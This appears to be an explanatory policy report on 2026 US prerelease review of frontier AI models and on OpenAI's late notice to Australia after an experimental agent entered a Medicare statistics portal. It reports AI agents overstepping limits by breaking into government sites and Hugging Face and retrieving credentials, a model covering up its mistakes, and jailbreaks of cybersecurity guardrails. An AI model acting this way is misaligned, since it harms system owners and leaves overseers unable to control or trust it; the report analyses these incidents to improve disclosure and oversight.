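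The government cited national security. According to NDTV, Anthropic believed officials had acted after learning that users could "jailbreak" Fable 5 by getting around the guardrails that stopped it from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product on that scale, and that the same standard, applied to every company, would halt nearly all new releases. The objection is somewhat persuasive, because researchers regularly find ways around the safeguards of leading models. It would be weaker if this jailbreak gave users most of Mythos's capabilities, but the public did not have the evidence to judge whether it did.

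Nearly two weeks later, the models were still unavailable, and Anthropic was in talks to restore them. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Anthropic eventually brought them back after working with the government to improve their security.

If officials had found the jailbreak during a 30-day review, Anthropic could have fixed it before releasing Fable 5, and nobody would have lost a product they relied on. This is probably the best argument for reviewing models before release. But Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, and that was not enough to prevent the recall. The company also needed to know what kind of weakness would lead officials to act and who would make that decision.

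Later that month, Altman told OpenAI employees that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6, its next model, to a short list of trusted partners before offering it more widely. The list had 20 partners, who would get access through Bedrock, an Amazon service for using AI models. Altman said officials had grown more anxious about the most advanced models, and that staff should work with the administration on its concerns even when the company disagreed.

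GPT-5.6 was released to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after that meeting. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI had first made significant changes to it at the government's request, but did not specify what they were. OpenAI's customers waited a little longer for a new model, while Anthropic's lost access to models they were already using. Unlike Anthropic, which was under a legal order, OpenAI had received a request, but it had good reason to comply after what had happened to Anthropic.

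### Altman's July briefings

OpenAI also planned to brief the government before releasing its next generation of models. On 21 July, its head of global public affairs, Chris Lehane, said that Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers the following week. The briefing would partly cover how the new models might affect work, where Lehane expected "some really interesting capabilities". A labour minister or a legislator would want to know about that, but a model's effect on jobs has no bearing on whether the NSA classes it as a covered frontier model. That procedure is built around hacking, so it would not have prompted this part of the briefing.

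On the same day, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Officials therefore had urgent questions for Altman about what the existing models had done and why OpenAI had not stopped them, separate from the new models' commercial promise. Claims Journal described the meetings before they took place, so its report is evidence of what OpenAI wanted to discuss, not of what Altman told anyone.

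Google also said on 21 July that it had let the government use a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. By the end of the month, all three leading American developers had recently worked with officials before a launch, but still had no written procedure to follow.

### A procedure that few people could read

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the final version to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies in the room were essentially working from memory, as Axios reported in September.

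Outsiders know about the framework through people who attended such meetings or heard about them. These people told Axios that it covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, few employees would have access, and logs would record who used it.

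Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to the version they would release. This avoids the confusion over versions that had complicated the argument about Mythos. But a flaw found a few days before a launch is expensive to fix, and a company that has already announced a date will be reluctant to move it. Developers could deal with this by telling officials during training what they expect a model to be capable of, as Belfield proposed, and then giving them the nearly finished model to test.

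The table compares the questions developers had in June with what was known in September, drawing on the text of the order and the accounts given to Axios.

| Question in June | Position in September |
|---|---|
| Whom should a developer brief? | The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, but officials from several agencies take part in the review, and companies were still unsure how to approach the government |
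| When, and how far ahead? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, with a version close to the final one |
| How much should it share? | The model itself, under strict security; what else the developer should explain is unclear |
| Which models count? | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks, a definition that companies found vague |

One person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may work for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff talk to officials every week, but it is of little use to a smaller company that is not part of those conversations. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that such a company might have to decide whether to join a scheme without having read it. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to Fortune's *Washington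 is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and neither they nor the public knew who the trusted partners were.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The security argument for classifying the NSA's tests does not apply to the rest of the framework, which the White House could have published. An adversary would learn nothing useful from knowing which office a developer contacts first, how long the review lasts or what the criteria are for choosing partners.

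On 9 September a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The coalition praised the aim of advancing AI safely but insisted that the review process be public. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered or who had access to it.

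### Testing in America before Britain

Conner also asked whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

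A senior American official gave two reasons: the developers were American companies, and the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners got the models. He said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* described it as a change. If the policy already existed, it seems to have had little effect on Britain's testers before that summer.

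By September, the effect was uneven. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, explaining that only certain US organisations could use it. But AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. British officials played down the request and said the two countries were working closely together.

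The delay also hurts the United States, because AISI's tests, like those of Mythos in April, are an independent check on developers' claims. Both governments still get a second opinion before the launch if AISI tests a week after American officials do, but American officials lose a check on their own work if AISI has to wait until after the launch or never gets the model. British banks and hospitals also run much the same software as American ones, so they face the same attacks with less time to prepare.

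### Where the process stood in December

On 29 September the heads of several companies signed a separate agreement with Trump at the White House. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the signers included Elon Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility that these steps could later become law.

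Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should trust companies so much to police themselves when they had just disclosed a series of break-ins by their own models. His colleague Shri Narayanan was more sympathetic and saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. AP noted that the companies were already doing some of what they had promised.

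Since then, most of the progress has been on the accord. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these dates but none for publishing the framework. The board committees could be valuable because auditors would give directors a regular source of information, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2023.

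Officials were also working on what developers should do after a safety incident. The framework presented in August included no process for reporting incidents publicly, even though the Hugging Face attack had become known two weeks earlier. In November, Trump's AI task force discussed progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

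By December, a large developer had a recognised way to get a model tested before release and knew roughly how long it would take. A small developer, a hospital or a member of Congress could not look up how the process worked. Federal law did not require anyone to take part. State laws such as SB 53 require some reports to state officials but do not give federal agencies early access to a model.

### Coordinated disclosure

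*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had already set out a more complete procedure, adapted from cybersecurity. A researcher who discovers a software flaw usually reports it privately, so that the maker can repair it before criminals hear about it. The paper proposed handling dangerous abilities in AI models in a similar way. "Dual-use" abilities have both harmful and beneficial uses, such as hacking skill, which helps both attackers and defenders.

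Suppose an engineer discovers that an unreleased model can break into widely used payment software. The engineer's company is the finder and reports the evidence to the government. An outside evaluator who discovered the same thing could also be a finder. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.

The report would go to a single clearinghouse, which O'Brien and colleagues call the coordinator. Its staff would check whether the evidence was credible, compare it with reports from other developers and decide how urgent it was. For instance, if two other companies had reported similar results that month, the coordinator would realise that the ability was spreading, which no single company could see.

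The coordinator passes serious reports to defenders, who can reduce the harm. In this case they would include CISA, the Treasury, the company that makes the payment software and perhaps the largest banks. If the ability concerned pathogens, the coordinator would turn to health and biosecurity officials instead. The developer would not need to know in advance which of dozens of offices was responsible, which would have answered the first question companies were asking in June.

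Defenders then analyse the capability further and respond to it, for example by repairing the software or asking the developer to strengthen its safeguards before launch. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to give the government an overview of dangerous capabilities and as much time as possible to deal with them.

| Step | Coordinated disclosure | The US procedure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Reports a dangerous ability when it is discovered; outsiders can report too | Developers can offer a model for review as its release approaches; the order provides no equivalent route for outsiders |
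| Clearinghouse | One office receives and sorts reports on all dangerous abilities | The NSA decides which models are covered, on hacking alone; a separate clearinghouse deals with software flaws |
| Defenders | The coordinator sends each report to those who can act on it | Trusted partners get the model early, but the selection criteria are not public |
| Follow-up | Defenders investigate further and respond | The new clearinghouse helps to prioritise repairs; no public rule requires anyone to report back on whether they worked |

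The order does create a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, with a narrower job than the coordinator's. It was to organise the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute fixes. That could help the volunteer maintainers whom Mythos's findings had overwhelmed in the spring. It would not tell a minister that three developers had each trained a model that was good at making weapons.

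The more important difference is that O'Brien and colleagues would start the process when a company discovers a capability, while the order ties it to a planned release. In the example, the company would report in January under their proposal. Under the order, if it planned to give the model to partners in September, the 30-day period would not begin until August, and the banks would have lost seven months. The order does allow a company to approach the government earlier, during development, but the company has little reason to do so if an early conversation might lead to restrictions.

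Under a capability-based system, a developer decides when a result is solid enough to count as a discovery, so it could delay a report by running fewer tests or describing a worrying score as preliminary. A planned release date is harder to disguise. The best arrangement would probably combine a report when a developer finds a dangerous capability with a test before release, whether or not the developer has reported one.

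OpenAI welcomed the June order but called on the same day for a binding national law, with mandatory tests by CAISI before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder noted that such a law would also benefit OpenAI commercially, since large companies can bear the cost of reviews more easily than small ones. In July the administration was considering a proposal, developed partly by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for an independent regulator that would vet models with help from industry. The proposal resembled a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A single regulator would make clear whom to contact, but if it relied heavily on industry, it would have to show that it was not just approving its own sponsors' models.

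### The case for briefing in stages

Supporters mainly argue that a staged process provides more time. Victoria Espinel heads the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software and AI companies. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), she praised the order for a "voluntary and phased approach" that would put critical infrastructure first and repair weaknesses early. Lehane also wanted a process that would get leading models to cybersecurity specialists, including those in allied countries.

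The order in which people are told about a new model matters. In a hypothetical case, a hospital group needs 45 days to repair its systems after it learns what the model can do. The government gets the model 60 days before the public, and trusted partners get it 30 days before. Attackers start using it on the day of public release.

| When the hospital group learns | Days it has before the public release | Days it is exposed to attack |
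|---|---|---|
| At the public release | 0 | 45 |
| With the trusted partners | 30 | 15 |
| When the government gets the model | 60 | 0 |

This is a strong argument for telling some people early, but the hospital benefits only if it is one of them. Each added partner increases the chance of a leak. If each partner independently had one chance in a thousand of leaking the model, the risk would be about 2 per cent with 20 partners, 14 per cent with 150 and 63 per cent with 1,000. Officials can avoid much of this trade-off by warning organisations without giving them the model. A hospital can repair its most exposed systems without running the model, and a warning that names no specific flaw is much less useful to an attacker.

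Trump's order directed CISA to make security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. If the government used its 30 days of early access only to test the model, and did not warn these organisations, the access would not help them.

In a private briefing, an NSA analyst can ask for a test the company left out, and a Treasury official can ask which banks use the affected software. George Ng, chief technology officer of the content-moderation company GGWP, thought the framework would let agencies see serious cybersecurity risks earlier without becoming an approval system.

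The third benefit is that written records would let officials compare what a company predicted at each briefing with what later happened, and judge its next warning accordingly. Ordinary conversations do not create such a record, particularly when officials change jobs, but an agreed form with dated predictions would. The June order does not require such a form, which could stay confidential.

### The case against

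Critics mainly doubted that the procedure was voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had actually established an involuntary licensing system, and it saw the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that disagrees with the foundation about much else, reached a similar view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

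The evidence partly supports them. The government pulled Fable 5 under export controls, not under the June framework, which did not yet exist. But a company that receives a request from the same government two weeks later will wonder what happens if it refuses. Even before the 12 June order, The Decoder had asked how voluntary such cooperation could be, citing the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic. A formal licence would at least come with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, which a developer can't count on when officials make an informal request.

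Officials also gain influence over who gets to buy a product first. For about two weeks, 20 organisations were to have a model that their competitors lacked. Early access to a hacking tool may be justified for a bank or a power company. But GPT-5.6 was a general model, also good at coding and other office work, and early access to that is simply a commercial advantage. Since the list of partners under the framework is secret, a company left out cannot tell whether officials judged it insecure, unimportant or politically unfriendly.

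No published evidence shows that officials chose partners as a favour. But Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration when it received the export-control order, and OpenAI was not. Officials may have had a sound technical reason for treating the two companies differently. Publishing the criteria would protect officials from suspicion and companies from abuse.

Secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking whether the reviews are good. The Federation of American Scientists, which proposed ways to strengthen the order, argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people should not have to accept AI's outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". After a review, the public might hear that the government had examined a model, but not what it had tested or found. Charnock and colleagues had warned of the same problem with embedded assessments.

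Most of these objections do not rule out confidential briefings. The government could publish the procedure, the criteria for partners and the name of each model it had reviewed, with a short statement of its findings once the most serious flaws had been fixed. It could also let AISI test at the same time. The objection about pressure is harder to answer, because any official who can restrict a company's exports has some power over it, even when making a polite request. Congress could limit that power by specifying in law when the government may delay a release and how a company can challenge the decision.

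### Briefing legislators

To write such a law, members of Congress would need to understand what they were regulating. The June order does not include them in the briefings. They depend on sessions such as the classified ones for House committee staff in April, on visits by executives like Altman, and on campaigners.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez, policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, describes briefing more than 70 members of the UK's parliament and devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. She writes that very few were up to date on AI or its risks. Most knew AI mainly from occasional use of a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and their staff were only slightly better informed.

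She put this down largely to a lack of time. A member of parliament has a handful of staff, who deal with constituents' problems and dozens of policy areas at once. Many of the members she met were still keen to learn. This suggests that a system card of several hundred pages will not reach the typical legislator, even one who would be interested in its contents. A half-hour meeting might reach them, if the speaker explains the subject in ordinary language and leaves something short for the staff to check.

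García Martínez's account usefully describes how such meetings go, but it is weaker evidence of what legislators learned. ControlAI wants governments to restrict the development of superintelligent AI and was asking the people it met to support its campaign. Those who accepted the invitation may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. Some later supported the campaign publicly, but a legislator can sign a statement without being able to explain the evidence behind it. ControlAI did not test legislators' knowledge before and after a meeting or measure whether they trusted what they had heard.

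Altman sells the models he tells legislators about, and ControlAI wants to stop the most powerful ones, so a legislator who hears from only one of them will get a partial picture even if both are honest. Congress could ask CAISI's testers to brief members on each model they review, with the developer and a critic in the room to answer questions. A member without technical training could then ask all three the same question, such as what the model can do that last year's could not, and see where their answers differ.

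## OpenAI's late notice to Australia of the Medicare portal breach

The American procedure for briefing officials applies to models that a developer plans to release. In June 2026, an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release got into non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The model reached nothing very sensitive. But the government learned of the breach only after 83 days, and the public after 97. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angrier about the late notice than OpenAI seems to have expected.

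In November, at a senator's request, the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. These let outsiders date nearly every step between the breach and the public announcement.

### What the agent did

OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions like those its users might ask. According to the company's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), this task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it gained access to the portal's non-public side and kept looking for the answer there.

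The agent read internal files, source code and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since published it, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*. He compared the portal's defences to a fence that was not very high, but was concerned that the agent had climbed it without anyone asking it to.

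OpenAI's review also found activity on three other sites: a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales, a health reporting system in Victoria and the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On the institute's website, the agents tried but failed to get around access controls. OpenAI reported no access to individual medical or criminal records on any of the three sites. It later added a fifth site, a New South Wales database of past bushfires, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*.

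### Ninety-seven days

Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used the documents to build a timeline in Australian time. The table divides the timeline into five delays.

| From | To | Days | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal, 19 June | OpenAI's security team has a record of it, 12 August | 54 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's record, 12 August | OpenAI emails Services Australia, 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
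| Email arrives, 10 September | Staff read it, 11 September | 1 | Government, though OpenAI chose the inbox |
| Staff read it, 11 September | Prime Minister's office learns of it, 19 September | 8 | Government |
| Prime Minister's office, 19 September | Albanese tells the public, 24 September | 5 | Government |

OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 97 days and the government for 14. The record of 12 August shows only that OpenAI knew by then. If it knew earlier, some of the 54 days before that date should be counted with the 29 after it, but OpenAI's total would still be 83.

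Most press reports date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States when the agent entered the portal, between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, which adds a day. The email went out on 9 September in California, so the delay is 83 days in either time zone. KBIA's report dates the breach to 18 July, which conflicts with the documents and is probably a slip. Albanese made his announcement in New York on Wednesday 23 September, when it was already Thursday in Australia.

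The first delay occurred because OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach. OpenAI began searching its old training and test runs only after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. The government had also missed the intrusion. Jane Hume, deputy leader of the opposition Liberal Party, said it was alarming that ministers had learned of it only from OpenAI, according to SBS News' *Jane Hume says 'we're missing the point' on OpenAI Medicare breach* (2026).

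The 29 days are a better test of OpenAI's candour, because by then it knew about the breach. The delay also gave anyone else who found the portal's weakness more time to use it. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took the site offline on 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had worked at the same pace, the site would have gone offline around 17 August, 29 days earlier.

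### The email of 10 September

OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to an address where the public can report security problems. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, and the cybersecurity team found it in its daily check on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later.

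In the text TechRadar published, OpenAI began by reporting "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". That was accurate, but it put the weakness in the government's website before OpenAI's conduct, so the notice read much like one from an outside researcher who had found a flaw. OpenAI recommended that the agency investigate and, before signing off with "Best", said it would be "glad to brief your security team and provide supporting evidence as available".

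Staff treated the email as a vulnerability report, which it appeared to be. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September with help from their penetration testers (specialists who try to break into systems to find weaknesses) and rated the incident "low" in impact. That was reasonable given the data involved. But a rating based on lost data could not reflect that this was, as Marles later said, the first time an AI agent was known to have gained unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems.

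The offer of a briefing was the most useful part of the notice, but OpenAI addressed it to the security team and left it to the agency to follow up. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency responsible for cybersecurity, contacted OpenAI on 16 September and helped arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco for 22 September. Gallagher said that until that briefing the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing.

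The email would have been little help to a minister, as the questions officials were still asking show. On 18 September one of Gallagher's staff asked whether OpenAI would announce the breach. Even after the technical briefing, Albanese could only assume that OpenAI had commercial reasons for researching medicine spending. A minister also couldn't tell from a phrase like "identified during our review" whether a model got in last week or three months ago.

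In its email, OpenAI wrote that its review had "found no evidence" that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials such as passwords and access keys. Officials repeated this to the minister in a written submission on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. OpenAI may have believed its original assurance, but the value of a "no evidence" finding depends on how thorough the search was, and the minister had no way of knowing that.

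HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing The Guardian Australia, reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had also used AI for some of the email's wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed the text and sent it. Kwon had told parliament in October that he did not think AI had been used but would check. The use of AI was embarrassing, but it matters less than the choice of inbox or the mistake about credentials, for which the people who reviewed the email were responsible.

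### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI first attributed the delay between discovering the breach and notifying Australia to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney and gave a parliamentary committee a fuller answer on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

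OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations around the world of incidents. A company that notified everyone at the first unusual log entry would waste a lot of other people's time.

That helps to explain why OpenAI took until August to find the breach, but it is a poor excuse for then waiting 29 days to report it. OpenAI already had the incident on record, and the extra month did not make the notice reliable, since it was short and wrong about credentials. Services Australia confirmed the flaw only four days after reading the email. The agency knew its own system best, and OpenAI could have let it do part of the validation in August.

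Kwon also said the company had written to a technical inbox because its staff thought of the breach "as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that they should have gone to ministers directly. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI therefore deserves some credit for sending it.

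OpenAI missed an easy chance to tell a minister about the breach in person. Altman met Marles, the deputy prime minister, on 1 September but did not mention it. The security team had recorded the breach 20 days earlier, and nobody emailed Services Australia until nine days after the meeting. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon told the committee internal communication about the breach "could have been much better". That suggests nobody had told Altman before the meeting. If so, had Marles asked about break-ins, Altman could have given a false answer that he believed was true.

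Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and work through the facts with them. He gave one example, from the week before the hearing, when the company told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, after an alarm went off during training. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same committee that his company would report such a case "within a matter of days, or sooner". He said Anthropic had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. Its promise depends on finding the incident first, and in August it discovered a break-in by Claude that dated from January.

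### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

Six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models behaving in ways it had not intended. In one, a model covered up its mistakes, and in another, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

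Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks.

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
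| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, and may involve notifying outsiders | No fixed timetable |

Tom's Hardware says the Medicare breach was probably missing from OpenAI's six published reports because it affected a third party. That put it on the slow track for disclosure, while the six reports came from the faster tracks. OpenAI had placed the Hugging Face attack in the same category, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

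A sensible reason to publish such cases later is to avoid pointing attackers to a website that is still open, as OpenAI would have done if it had described the breach in August. Even on 16 September, the portal had been offline for barely a day. OpenAI said the six reports were not a full account of the cases it knew about and did not reflect their full severity.

OpenAI's framework sets firm deadlines for the milder cases but none for those in which a model has entered someone else's computers. For publication, it promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible". If the 12-day track had started on 12 August, it would have ended on 28 August, before Altman met Marles. OpenAI could keep an open-ended schedule for publication and still set a short deadline for telling the victim, who can't repair a weakness without knowing about it.

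OpenAI's record gives outsiders reason to want a firmer promise. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company had acknowledged some incidents only after others made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Reuters had also reported that OpenAI officials knew their agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. Under the framework, OpenAI's staff make that kind of judgement.

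### Who decided when the public would know

The new framework worried Gallagher's office. On 18 September a staff member read about its six- and twelve-day targets and emailed Garrett McDonald, head of information security at Services Australia, to ask whether either target applied to the breach and whether OpenAI would make the breach public. McDonald later texted the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing "without mutual agreement".

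The officials had some good reasons to want this. They were still checking the server's logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported, and had not yet had their technical briefing. A minister who announced the breach that day could not have answered basic questions about it. The public heard about the breach within two days of the briefing on 22 September.

Even so, an agreement like that would have let either side delay the news indefinitely, and both had something to be embarrassed about. OpenAI's model had broken in, and Services Australia had neither noticed the breach nor read the warning promptly. Officials were also thinking about how their own conduct would look. On 19 September a member of Gallagher's office suggested briefing Australia's AI Safety Institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute heard that same day, nine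 days after the email, although its job is to understand such incidents.

OpenAI's delay was more serious than the government's. During its 14 days, the government confirmed the flaw, closed the portal and began repairs, and citizens could have done little with the news in the meantime. In *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* (2026), Shakeel Hashim of Transformer treated OpenAI's slowness as the most troubling part of the affair and called it the clearest evidence yet that the company was not identifying and disclosing such incidents properly. The tabled documents, released two months later, support his criticism of the delay and show that the government's internal reporting was also slow.

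### The taskforce and the planned law

Albanese spoke to Altman in New York before making the announcement, and said Altman had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". The government then set up a taskforce under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, whose members include ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The taskforce is reviewing whether the government's procedures suit incidents caused by AI and why its security agencies did not detect this one. Investigators are also examining the portal.

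Ministers asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and Albanese said the government would consider referring the matter to the police. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but Marles stressed that nobody had asked the agent to break in. The taskforce is therefore also considering whether the law fits a case where the software intruded on its own and the company learned of it weeks later.

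The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome that. Kwon said it would set "clear expectations". Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, was more sceptical, and said that AI companies calling for regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already".

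A reporting deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, would have shortened only the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery of the breach and its notice to Australia, not the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. It might even reward companies for looking less often. Australia could require developers to report three dates for every incident: when it happened, when they found it and when they told those affected. Officials could then see whether a developer that notifies people quickly is slower than others to discover incidents.

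OpenAI cut off live internet access in the kind of research environment where the breach occurred and gave models stored copies of web pages instead. It also paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models until it was confident in further safeguards. On 28 September it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), promising to "rebuild trust with the Australian people".

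Nobody has measured how much trust OpenAI lost. A JWS Research poll reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) found that 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, but it dates from August, before they heard about the breach. Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed reduces trust more than admitting something oneself, which suggests that OpenAI made a mistake by leaving the announcement to the prime minister. Australia's government is still seeking investment from American AI companies, but that is weak evidence of whether ministers believe them.

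### A notice that a minister could use

OpenAI could have sent a notice like the one below on 13 August. The example uses what the company later disclosed and assumes that its checks were still incomplete.

> To: Office of the Minister for Government Services; Chief Information Security Officer, Services Australia; Australian Signals Directorate
>
> Subject: OpenAI model entered a Medicare statistics website without permission
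>
> On 19 June, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. We had asked it to research medicine spending and had not asked or allowed it to enter those parts of the site. We found out this week, while reviewing old tests. The model read internal files and wrote to the server. We have seen no sign that it reached patients' records, but we have not finished checking. We do not yet know whether it obtained passwords or access keys, so we recommend treating them as exposed. The weakness is probably still open, and we recommend taking the site offline today. Our engineers can give yours the technical details now, over a secure line. We have also found activity on three other Australian government sites and are contacting their operators today. We have not made this public. We suggest a joint announcement once the site is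 secure, and no later than 27 August. We will update you by 5 pm tomorrow. [Name], a senior executive, is available at any hour on [number].

A minister's adviser could read this message in about a minute and know whose model it was, what to do that day and what not to promise in public. It omits technical details because many people will handle it. An unnecessary warning about passwords would do OpenAI no harm, whereas the assurance OpenAI actually gave went into a minister's briefing and then proved wrong. The announcement deadline gives the agency two weeks for repairs and stops either side from delaying the news indefinitely.

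A company lawyer might object to the first paragraph, particularly if the government could later ask whether an offence had occurred. But OpenAI admitted the same facts in its real email, in wording that made them harder to notice.

The better objection is that ministers would get too many messages. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, and ministers would soon stop reading if they were told about every suspicious log entry. Developers could send ministers messages like this only after confirmed entry into a government system, and send lesser cases to security teams. They would sometimes have to correct an early message, but closing a statistics website for a few days mainly inconveniences researchers, so a minister could reasonably act before OpenAI was certain.

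## Encryption weaknesses reported to the US government in late 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government but would not publish the details, which an attacker could use long before everyone had replaced the weak systems. Services Australia could take the Medicare portal offline to stop anyone else from using its weakness, but nobody can switch off the internet's encryption. This is a much better reason for secrecy than OpenAI had in Australia, but it left the public with very little to check.

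### What encryption protects and why repair takes years

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks use it for payments, hospitals for records and messaging apps for private conversations. Digital signatures, which depend on similar mathematics, show that a website belongs to a bank or that a software update came from its maker.

These methods rely on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse, and a mathematical weakness is a shortcut for reversing them. Mario Gongora's *Digital security* illustrates the difference in difficulty with prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Most people can multiply 53 by 59 on paper, but finding the two primes that multiply to 3,127 takes much longer, and real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

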